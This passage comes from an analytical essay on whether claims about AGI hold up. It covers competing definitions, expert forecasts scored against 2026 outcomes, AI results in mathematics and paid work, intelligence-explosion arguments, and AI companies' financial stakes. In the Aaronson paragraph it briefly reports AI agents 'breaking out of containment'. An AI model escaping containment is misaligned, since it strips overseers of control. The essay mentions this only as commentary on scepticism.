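### Making the term measurable

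The obvious reply to all these critics is to define AGI well enough to measure it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper starts from a psychological model that divides human intelligence into broad abilities, and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. An AI can earn up to 10 percentage points in each of ten areas, such as knowledge, reasoning and memory, and a total of 100% means AGI.

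OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

The 33 authors include Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about current AI, and Eric Schmidt, who expects a great deal from AGI. People who disagree about how soon AGI will arrive therefore agreed on what would count as AGI, which is necessary for a checkable forecast.

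The score still depends on debatable choices. Hendrycks and colleagues weight all ten areas equally, so a model that scored zero on memory storage and perfectly on everything else would get 90%, even though an employee who could never remember anything new would be nearly impossible to work with. They also say they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, so a government couldn't tell from a high score how many jobs AI could do.

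Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg and wrote their paper at Google DeepMind, propose giving the same tasks to an AI and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The tasks would cover ten mental faculties, and the results would show how the AI compares with the adults on each one, without a single total. An AI that scored above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on each faculty.

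So far this is only a plan for a test. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with hypothetical systems. They don't think existing benchmarks are good enough to carry it out, because the benchmarks leave large gaps in areas such as learning, attention and social cognition. They write that the lack of a clear framework "fuels subjective claims". Researchers at a leading AI company therefore accept much of the critics' first premise.

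The chief executive of Burnell and colleagues' own company, Demis Hassabis, has suggested a very different test. According to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), he expects AGI within two to three years and has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Almost no human could pass it, whereas Burnell and colleagues compare AI with ordinary adults.

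Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that careful definitions can avoid some of the traps, but argue that "intelligence" and "generality" have cultural associations that encourage hype however well anyone defines AGI. Later events partly support them. Eleven months after Hendrycks and colleagues published their definition, Huang and Brockman declared that AGI had arrived, and neither used that definition or any other.

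Even careful researchers can define AGI inconsistently. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's post describes the AGI milestone as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a much higher standard than the 90th percentile.

Another reply is that a vague forecast can still be clearly wrong. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. He didn't specify a test, but in 1985 computers still fell far short on any reasonable reading of his prediction.

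The vagueness of "AGI" matters most when AI meets some reasonable definitions and fails others, as it does now. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser (2026) writes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI still lacks essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived when AI systems gained language, because people could then ask them to do an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, disagrees and thinks a truly intelligent system would learn much better from far less text.

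### "Human reasoning in 2026", judged in December 2026

Von der Leyen in effect forecast that AI will approach human reasoning in 2026. Whether this has come true by December 2026 depends on how one defines approaching human reasoning.

Under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, the prediction came true, at least if "reasoning" is taken to exclude other abilities. One of their ten areas is solving new problems on the spot, and GPT-5 had already earned 7 of the 10 points there in 2025. GPT-6 Astra has since been tested on ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal for itself. According to the AGI Society, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels.

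Under Amodei's definition, the answer depends on what "approach" means. AI has clearly reached the required level in mathematics. The AGI Society reports that in September OpenAI disclosed an internal model's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and used Astra to formalise and verify it.

But Amodei also requires Nobel-level ability in most other relevant fields, and more skill with a computer than the most capable humans. GPT-6 Astra scored only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that Astra worked faster than Goertzel but did nothing Goertzel couldn't do alone. This is one user's impression, but a system that met Amodei's definition should have done better.

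The AGI Society adds that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was more capable than Astra, so the achievements of several systems don't show that any one of them has every ability. So it is fair to say that AI has approached Amodei's standard, but not that it has reached it. MLex's report of the speech replaced "approach" with "reach", which would make a defensible forecast false.

Under LEAP's definition, the forecast failed, because LEAP requires AI to beat nine out of ten professionals in every desk job, and AI models still fall short of competent professionals on much open-ended work. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert did not expect AI to meet this standard until 2050, if it happens this century. A supporter could answer that AI is still "approaching" the standard, but if any progress counts as approaching, almost no outcome would have proved the forecast wrong.

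Von der Leyen's forecast was right if she meant that AI would soon match most adults at unfamiliar puzzles, but that would have been a fairly weak reason to rethink the EU budget. AI that could do most office work better than nearly all professionals would have been a much stronger reason, but if she meant that, her forecast was wrong.

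## What the evidence and the forecasts show

The critics' second premise is that the evidence does not support the AGI claims that people can check. In 2025 they relied mainly on a survey of AI researchers and a mathematical proof. Both are weaker than they first appear, and much better evidence has come out since.

### The survey and the proof

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in March 2025 in its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Scaling means building larger models and training them with more data and computing power.

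The question didn't mention a date, so this figure doesn't show that three-quarters of researchers thought AGI was far away, though people often cite it as if it did. A researcher who expected a new method to produce AGI by 2028 would have answered "unlikely", and so would one who thought AGI impossible. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Companies were just starting to train models to reason at length before answering. One respondent might have called this more scaling, and another a new idea. Newport's *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* (2026), a sceptical essay, makes the related point that many of the most impressive AI systems have little to do with language models.

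The survey is better evidence against the narrower claim that companies already know how to build AGI and only need more chips. Altman came close to saying this in January 2025, when he said he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build it. Most of the researchers who answered the survey evidently disagreed.

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, went much further and claimed to prove that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by training a system on human behaviour. Their proof assumes that someone could do this quickly, then shows that the same person could quickly solve a problem that computer scientists believe has no quick solution:

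1. Imagine an engineer working in ideal conditions. She can use any learning method and collect as many error-free examples as she likes, each showing a situation and what a person might do in it.
2. She needs a program of limited length that acts like a human slightly more often than chance. If $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours and $B_s$ the set of human-like ones in situation $s$, the program must choose from $B_s$ with probability at least $|B_s|/|B| + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small margin.
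3. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara studied a similar puzzle. Given examples of inputs labelled 0 or 1, decide whether some short program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.
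4. The engineer could treat Hirahara's inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours. If her method found a program that beat chance, she would know that a perfect one existed.
5. A fast way to learn human-like behaviour would therefore be a fast way to solve an NP-hard problem. Almost all computer scientists think that's impossible, though nobody has proved it.

Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), objects to an assumption that the fourth step needs. The engineer's method only has to work on examples of human behaviour, but Hirahara's examples can come from anywhere, including sources designed to be as hard as possible. A method that learned well from people might fail on those, in which case it would not solve an NP-hard problem. Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof: defining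 "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases, and accounting for the fact that real learning systems find some patterns much more easily than others.

Nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of the easy cases, but van Rooij and colleagues claim a proof, so it is up to them to show that it is one of the hard ones. Their argument uses no facts about humans, so if it worked, it would also rule out learning to imitate chess players slightly better than chance, which computers have done for years. The theorem may well be correct about learning from arbitrary data, but it gives no reason to doubt a forecast of AGI by 2030 or any other date.

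### What the expert panel expected

The LEAP survey is more useful because its respondents give dates and probabilities. Its first results appeared on 10 November 2025, the same day as the open letter to von der Leyen, so the signatories couldn't have used them.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them. They include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The experts answer a new set of questions each month, as do members of the public and "superforecasters", people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote out their reasons.

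According to Murphy and colleagues, leaders of the top AI companies were predicting that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029. Of three scenarios for 2030, the "rapid" one was closest to what some of these leaders had claimed, and experts on average gave it a 23% chance of being the best match. They gave 28% to a "slow" scenario in which AI stays close to its 2025 level, which leaves about 49% for "moderate" progress.

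Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers to the survey. The differences between the groups were small and rarely statistically significant, which is relevant to whether financial motives influenced their answers.

The 23% is a forecast of what the average panelist will say in 2030, not the chance that company leaders are right. Each of the three scenarios has to cover a wide range of outcomes, and a world that falls between "moderate" and "rapid" is assigned to whichever is slightly closer. The world could therefore match "rapid" best without containing AGI. The figure shows that most of the panel rejected the leaders' dates, but also that the experts took very fast progress seriously. Someone who told a government in 2025 that such progress was baseless speculation would have been disagreeing with the panel too.

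In spring 2026, the panel forecast when AGI itself would arrive, using its own demanding definition. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80% by the 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

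Company leaders remain far more confident. In early 2026, Amodei thought "powerful AI" was one or two years away, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*. His definition differs from LEAP's but is also very demanding, so the difference in definitions can't explain much of a gap of more than 20 years.

Other surveys show how much the wording matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that AI models largely drafted and human researchers checked, discusses a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect labour to be fully automated until 2116. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164. Different phrasings of the same definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

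Sarma and colleagues conclude that AGI forecasting is immature, partly because so few forecasts have come due that nobody knows which methods work. They also find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. This is some evidence that AGI is closer than people used to think, although the methods aren't fully independent, since the forecasters are all watching the same AI models.

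### When the panel was too slow

Several of LEAP's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked, and the experts often underestimated progress. In late 2025 they predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was five of 15 problems, and earlier models had already solved three between them, so the advance was smaller than it sounds, but the experts had expected it to take five years.

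The largest surprise came in mathematics. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. The problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one since the list appeared in 2000.

Two of the problems were solved in autumn 2026. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, explains that smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem statement allows such a force, though the case without one was still open when Aaronson wrote. The solution is 166 pages long and cost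 OpenAI at least about $15 million in computing. In November Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

According to Stenseke's *Välkommen till singulariteten!* (2026), OpenAI released 719 manuscripts on 6 October, each solving a well-known open problem or making substantial progress on one.

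A 60% forecast of something that then happens isn't wrong, but the early timing is harder to excuse. The median expert's 60%, spread evenly over the years to 2040, comes to about 4% a year, and most experts probably thought the early years less likely than the later ones. They would have put the chance of a solution by September 2026 at about 5%, and the quarter who gave less than 30% would have put it under 3%. One such surprise could be bad luck, but the panel also underestimated AI at programming, and the institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated AI on three other tests.

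The mathematical results also don't show that AGI is close. Mathematics suits current AI unusually well because a computer can check every step of a proof, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that work. Nobody can check a business plan or a diplomatic strategy that way. Humans also contributed to the results, and the panel's question required only substantial help from AI. Aaronson reports a dispute over who did what on Navier–Stokes, but everyone agrees that the solution builds on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

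The panel also gave its 2050 date before these results, in April and May 2026. Some of the experts would probably choose an earlier year now.

### Longer tasks and paid work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model is estimated to complete half the time. Most of the tasks are in software. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. It estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

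The exact figures are uncertain. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours. An earlier issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, *AI 157 burn the boats*, called the estimate "highly noisy" but still treated it as mostly invalidating the researcher Ajeya Cotra's prediction that horizons would reach only 24 hours by the end of the year. With a doubling every 3.6 months, 14.5 hours in February would have become about 80 hours by November. The change of tasks makes the February and November figures hard to compare, but Cotra's forecast no longer looks bad.

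A success rate of 50% would also be unacceptable in most jobs. Horizons are much shorter at 80%. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts predicted that the best 80% horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that the median expert didn't expect an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030. If the recent trend has continued, AI will reach eight hours about three years sooner.

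The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures something closer to ordinary employment. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counts how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% thirteen months later.

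This is an astonishing improvement for one year, and it still leaves AI worse than the freelancer on most of the projects.

Epoch AI, a research group, applied a stricter standard when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model did any task as well as Epoch expects of its staff. Graded by hand against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble identifying the important findings.

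A model can average 82% and still completely fail to meet the standard. A report with sound analysis and the wrong main conclusion might earn most of the marks, but an employer couldn't publish it. A model might improve for years on graded tests while people still had to check and finish its work. The remaining 18-point gap might instead close in the next two releases, as gaps on many older tests have. Epoch AI's result doesn't show which will happen, but it does rule out the claim that AI already matches professionals on every kind of task.

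### Ten predictions under one rule

Both sides like to quote each other's worst predictions, so a fairer comparison applies the same rule to everyone. A forecast qualifies if its deadline passed by 5 December 2026 or if events had already settled it by then. It is right if what the speaker described, in the ordinary sense of the words, happened by the deadline, and wrong if it happened later or not at all. A forecast that something "may" or "could" happen gets no score, because no outcome could refute it.

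The leaders' forecasts come from Altman's essays *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), *Reflections* (2025) and *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Musk's April 2024 interview on X with the fund manager Nicolai Tangen, Zuckerberg's January 2025 conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, and Amodei's March 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a critic of language models, made one of the four sceptical forecasts in a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman. The other three come from Gary Marcus's newsletter posts *Dear Elon Musk* (May 2022), *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4* (December 2022) and *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (January 2025). Marcus appears three times because few other sceptics publish forecasts definite enough to score.

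| Speaker | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2021 | Within five years, programs will read legal documents and give medical advice | Chatbots were doing both by 2023 | Right |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025 | Models still fell short of professionals on much open-ended work | Wrong |
| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 the first AI agents "may" join the workforce and change what companies produce | Coding agents spread, with disputed effects | No score |
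| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | In 2025 companies will probably have AI that works as a mid-level engineer | Agents wrote a lot of code but needed close supervision | Wrong |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Even at Anthropic, the reported share was "over 80%" in May 2026 | Wrong |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will likely bring systems that can find novel insights | AI solved famous open problems in mathematics | Right |
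| LeCun, 2022 | A model trained on text will never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Chatbots answered such questions correctly by 2023 | Wrong |
| Marcus, May 2022 | In 2029 AI will still be unable to turn arbitrary written proofs into a form that computers can check | An OpenAI model did this for the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof | Wrong |
| Marcus, December 2022 | GPT-4 will still often make things up fluently | OpenAI acknowledged this when it released the model | Right |
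| Marcus, January 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | No system met any demanding definition | Right |

The figures for Anthropic, from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), also bear on Zuckerberg's forecast. In March 2026, AI completed only 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with no more than high-level human supervision. If a leading AI company could hand over so little of its work, it is hard to argue that AI had reached the level of a mid-level engineer by December 2025.

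Two of these scores are debatable. Someone could read "arbitrary" proofs as every proof ever written, in which case Marcus's prediction stays open until 2029. Amodei missed by months, on a number that was in the low single digits when he made his forecast. An investor or minister who dismissed that forecast entirely would have been further from the truth than one who believed it and added a year.

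Ten forecasts can't establish anyone's overall accuracy, and a different selection would give different totals, so the kinds of mistake are more informative. The company leaders did well when they predicted a particular ability and badly when they predicted that AI would match or replace a whole person by a given date. All three of their wrong forecasts were too early. The sceptics were right that AGI wouldn't arrive at once and that models would remain unreliable, but wrong when they named something AI wouldn't be able to do.

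The evidence partly supports the critics' second premise. It supports their doubts about the earliest dates predicted for AGI, several of which have already passed without it. But it doesn't justify a general dismissal of company leaders' claims about progress, because the leaders have sometimes predicted the speed of improvement more accurately than the panel of experts.

### Whether AI research can speed itself up

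Many of the shortest timelines depend on AI taking over the work of improving AI. In the scenario Williams (2026) describes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, known as an intelligence explosion, AI does most AI research within a few years, the resulting feedback loop greatly speeds up progress, and systems far beyond human ability follow soon afterwards. Some leaders talk as if this had begun. In June 2025 Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes him and then asks whether AI has really crossed that line.

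Chan and colleagues make the most careful recent case for taking the idea seriously. The group includes the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. They say this automation could cause an intelligence explosion but don't predict one, and they call their evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

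Much of the argument depends on the returns to research effort, $r$. Suppose the efficiency of AI software, $S$, grows with the total research effort so far, $R$, as $S \propto R^r$. Once AI does all the research, better software means a larger AI workforce, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to $S$. The growth rate of $S$ is then proportional to $R^{r-1}$. If $r$ is greater than 1, the growth rate keeps rising. If $r$ is less than 1, the growth rate falls, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce.

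Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of $r$, which are between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If $r$ stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster than it is today within about a year and a half of full automation.

The argument depends heavily on those two conditions. The estimates are highly uncertain and rely on limited data from a period when people did the research. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if those experiments have to grow as fast as the largest models do, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an explosion. A single training run can also take three months or more. Chan and colleagues discuss all of these limits and accept that the productivity gains so far are too small to start the process.

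Other researchers are less convinced. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says the dynamics of self-improvement are poorly understood and that it may fizzle out, partly because the supply of good feedback on a model's work may not grow fast enough. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research wouldn't be enough to produce superintelligence. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds the field divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

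The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls the claim that AI is likely to become smarter than humans by 2030 "completely baseless" in a video quoted in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026). She argues that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would need to carry out to build a machine smarter than us, because nobody knows how to build one. If people did know, she reasons, they would have built it already. She concludes that it is pure speculation to say machines will soon be able to do it.

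Häggström, who works at the same Stockholm institute, replies that this argument would apply to every technology that doesn't exist yet. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By Hattiangadi's reasoning, Einstein and Szilard would have had no rational basis for warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in 1939.

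Häggström is right that the argument proves too much. It also misdescribes how people build AI. Engineers set up a training process and find out afterwards what the model can do, without working out the operations in advance. If Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, nobody at Anthropic could have listed the steps beforehand. But the nuclear example supports Häggström less than it seems to, because by August 1939 physicists had already split uranium atoms and measured the neutrons that a chain reaction would need, whereas nobody has yet observed AI research accelerating in the way that an intelligence explosion requires.

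Hattiangadi's conclusion also conflicts less with that of Chan and colleagues than the word "baseless" suggests. She denies that smarter-than-human AI is *likely* by 2030, and they claim only that an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for, so they could both be right. Her further claim that there is no rational basis for concern conflicts more with their view, because a government can reasonably prepare for something it thinks has a 10% chance of happening.

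Aaronson, a computer scientist who used to doubt that AI would transform the world in our lifetimes, has lost patience with scepticism of any kind. Twenty years ago, he writes, he and his most sceptical colleagues would have said that clear warnings would come first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment or solving Millennium Prize Problems, and that the time to panic would be then. Now that both have happened, he objects to the "neverending shell game" in which sceptics shrug off each achievement and name a new one that would change their minds.

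The charge is fair against anyone who named such a test and dropped it once AI passed. It also gives people like Marcus, who write their tests down in advance, a reason to say how the failed ones have changed their views. But many sceptics never said that a great theorem would convince them, and an economist who has always asked whether AI can run a department isn't changing the test by still asking. Aaronson himself moves quickly from what AI has done in mathematics to the view that the rest of our lives will mostly revolve around AI. That may be true, but the front-page news he cites doesn't establish it.

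Sceptics and believers could both avoid changing their criteria later by committing to a measure now. One candidate is the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that share passes 90% and new models still arrive no faster than before, the limits on computing power and experiments are probably real, and those who expect an intelligence explosion should push their dates back by years.

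## What AI companies and their leaders gain from the claims

The third of the critics' five premises, that people who make AGI claims gain financially from them, is the easiest to support. Investors pay today for the profits they expect a company to make later, so its value rises as soon as they expect larger profits.

### How a forecast becomes money

Suppose investors think a company has a 10% chance of building AGI, and that AGI would make it worth $10 trillion. That possibility adds $1 trillion to the company's value today. If a persuasive interview with the chief executive raises their estimate to 15%, the company's value rises by another $500 billion, even if its technology has not improved.

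This sum ignores the wait. Money that arrives later is worth less now, because investors could have earned a return on it in the meantime. If $p$ is the probability, $X$ the payoff, $r$ the yearly return that investors want and $t$ the number of years until the payoff, the possibility is worth:

$$V = \frac{pX}{(1+r)^t}$$

With a 10% chance of a $10 trillion payoff and a 10% annual return, $V$ is about $386 billion if AGI is ten years away and $621 billion if it is five years away. A chief executive who convinces investors that AGI is five years away instead of ten therefore adds $235 billion to $V$, even if the investors think AGI is no more likely than before.

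The purest example is probably Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The AI Now Institute cites a March 2025 report that the company was already worth $30 billion. It had no product, and the only one it planned was superintelligence.

The institute argues that AGI talk has a "market-preserving function", because it keeps money flowing into the chips and data centres that the largest AI companies need. Its evidence is mainly that companies make these claims while raising money, which doesn't show how much less investors would have put in without the claims.

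Investors in Anthropic seem to have responded more to its revenue than to its forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. In March 2025, when the company told the White House to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, it was worth $61.5 billion. Just over a year later, it was worth $965 billion (Fortune, 2026), though its forecast had hardly changed. Its quarterly revenue grew from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in the year to September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The effects of revenue and forecasts are hard to separate completely, because fast-growing sales also make a bold forecast easier to believe.

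### The AGI clause

For nearly seven years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause to July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

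The companies needed a firmer definition than "most economically valuable work". In December 2024 The Information reported that they had agreed on one based on profit. OpenAI would achieve AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition still left some room for judgment, since someone would have had to decide whether a system *could* earn that much before it had done so.

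Under the clause, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from a delay. In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and suggested that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%. The AI Now Institute cites the growth benchmark in its critique of AGI claims. Nadella may well be right, but he had a commercial reason to choose a benchmark that would be hard to meet.

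In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, so OpenAI still stood to gain a lot of money from a successful declaration.

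Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the clause on 27 April 2026. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI pays it a capped share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". According to The Decoder, Microsoft now profits mainly as a major shareholder in OpenAI. This largely reverses Microsoft's old interest, because a shareholder gains when other investors expect OpenAI to reach AGI soon.

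Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that he thought "we're there", almost five months after the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft ended. His statement couldn't have freed OpenAI from any payment to Microsoft, so a critic who thinks he had a financial motive has to point to the value of OpenAI's shares.

### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that the offering raised about $93.5 billion at $83 a share, of which $91.6 billion went to the company. Existing shareholders sold only about 2% of the shares on offer. The Associated Press put the company's value after the first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion, about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The buyers clearly expected the business to grow much larger, though not necessarily through AGI.

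Companies that sell shares this way must publish a prospectus describing their business and its risks. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history" and looks forward to an "age of miracles", according to Garfinkle's *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in an earlier draft, the company bet that AI would change the economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity and the internet.

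The prospectus also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Its risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The length is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

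The passage closest to a timeline claim came in an amendment on 2 November. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold in its safety policy. The word "may" makes this impossible to refute, like Altman's forecast about agents in the workforce. But it is more credible than the same words in an interview, because Anthropic based it on internal estimates and put it in a document where a misleading statement can make the company liable to investors.

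Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is for AI to improve AI, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If so, people who bought the shares were partly betting that AI would improve itself. Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, to make Anthropic sound as much as possible like a normal company. If he is right, some of Anthropic's more dramatic language was unhelpful at the time it had the most to sell.

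Anthropic could probably have raised a great deal of money without mentioning advanced AI. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. According to Mowshowitz, the company had raised $141 billion before the flotation and still had $131 billion of it. Its net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 came from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, not from spending.

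Anthropic's future costs are much larger. Rijo reports commitments of about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all for computing. That averages about $45 billion a year, less than the $68 billion a year Anthropic would bring in at its third-quarter rate. The payments will probably be uneven, and Anthropic has other costs besides computing. Still, it doesn't obviously need AGI to pay its bills, though it needs customers to keep buying and had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

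### The investor and the chip seller

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, had a clear financial interest when he said at the White House on 21 January 2025 that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow. He was there to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion over four years on American data centres for OpenAI. Son was to chair the project, and SoftBank was responsible for its finances. SoftBank already owned shares in OpenAI, and about ten weeks later it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in the company.

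Son's case also shows that a financial interest in a claim doesn't prove the person making it is insincere. SoftBank sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion in October 2025, partly to pay for its bets on AI. Someone who privately thought AGI was far away would have had more reason to sell OpenAI shares than to buy them. Son has also been wrong before. SoftBank lost more than $10 billion on the office-rental company WeWork.

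Jensen Huang's position is different because Nvidia gets paid when it delivers its chips, whether or not anyone uses them to build AGI. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, its data-centre business brought in about $115 billion of its $130 billion in revenue. Nvidia also sells to rival AI companies, so it gains if they all think they are in a race, whichever of them wins.

Nvidia has lately taken on more of its customers' risk. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says Nvidia is "essentially backstopping" huge debts for OpenAI's data centres, and that OpenAI will buy Nvidia's chips in return. If expectations for AI fall, Nvidia could lose sales and have to cover some of those debts.

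### Circular financing

Deals in which a supplier invests in its own customer are often called circular. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in extra sales and also owns part of a company that has just raised $10 billion. Both companies look more successful, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet.

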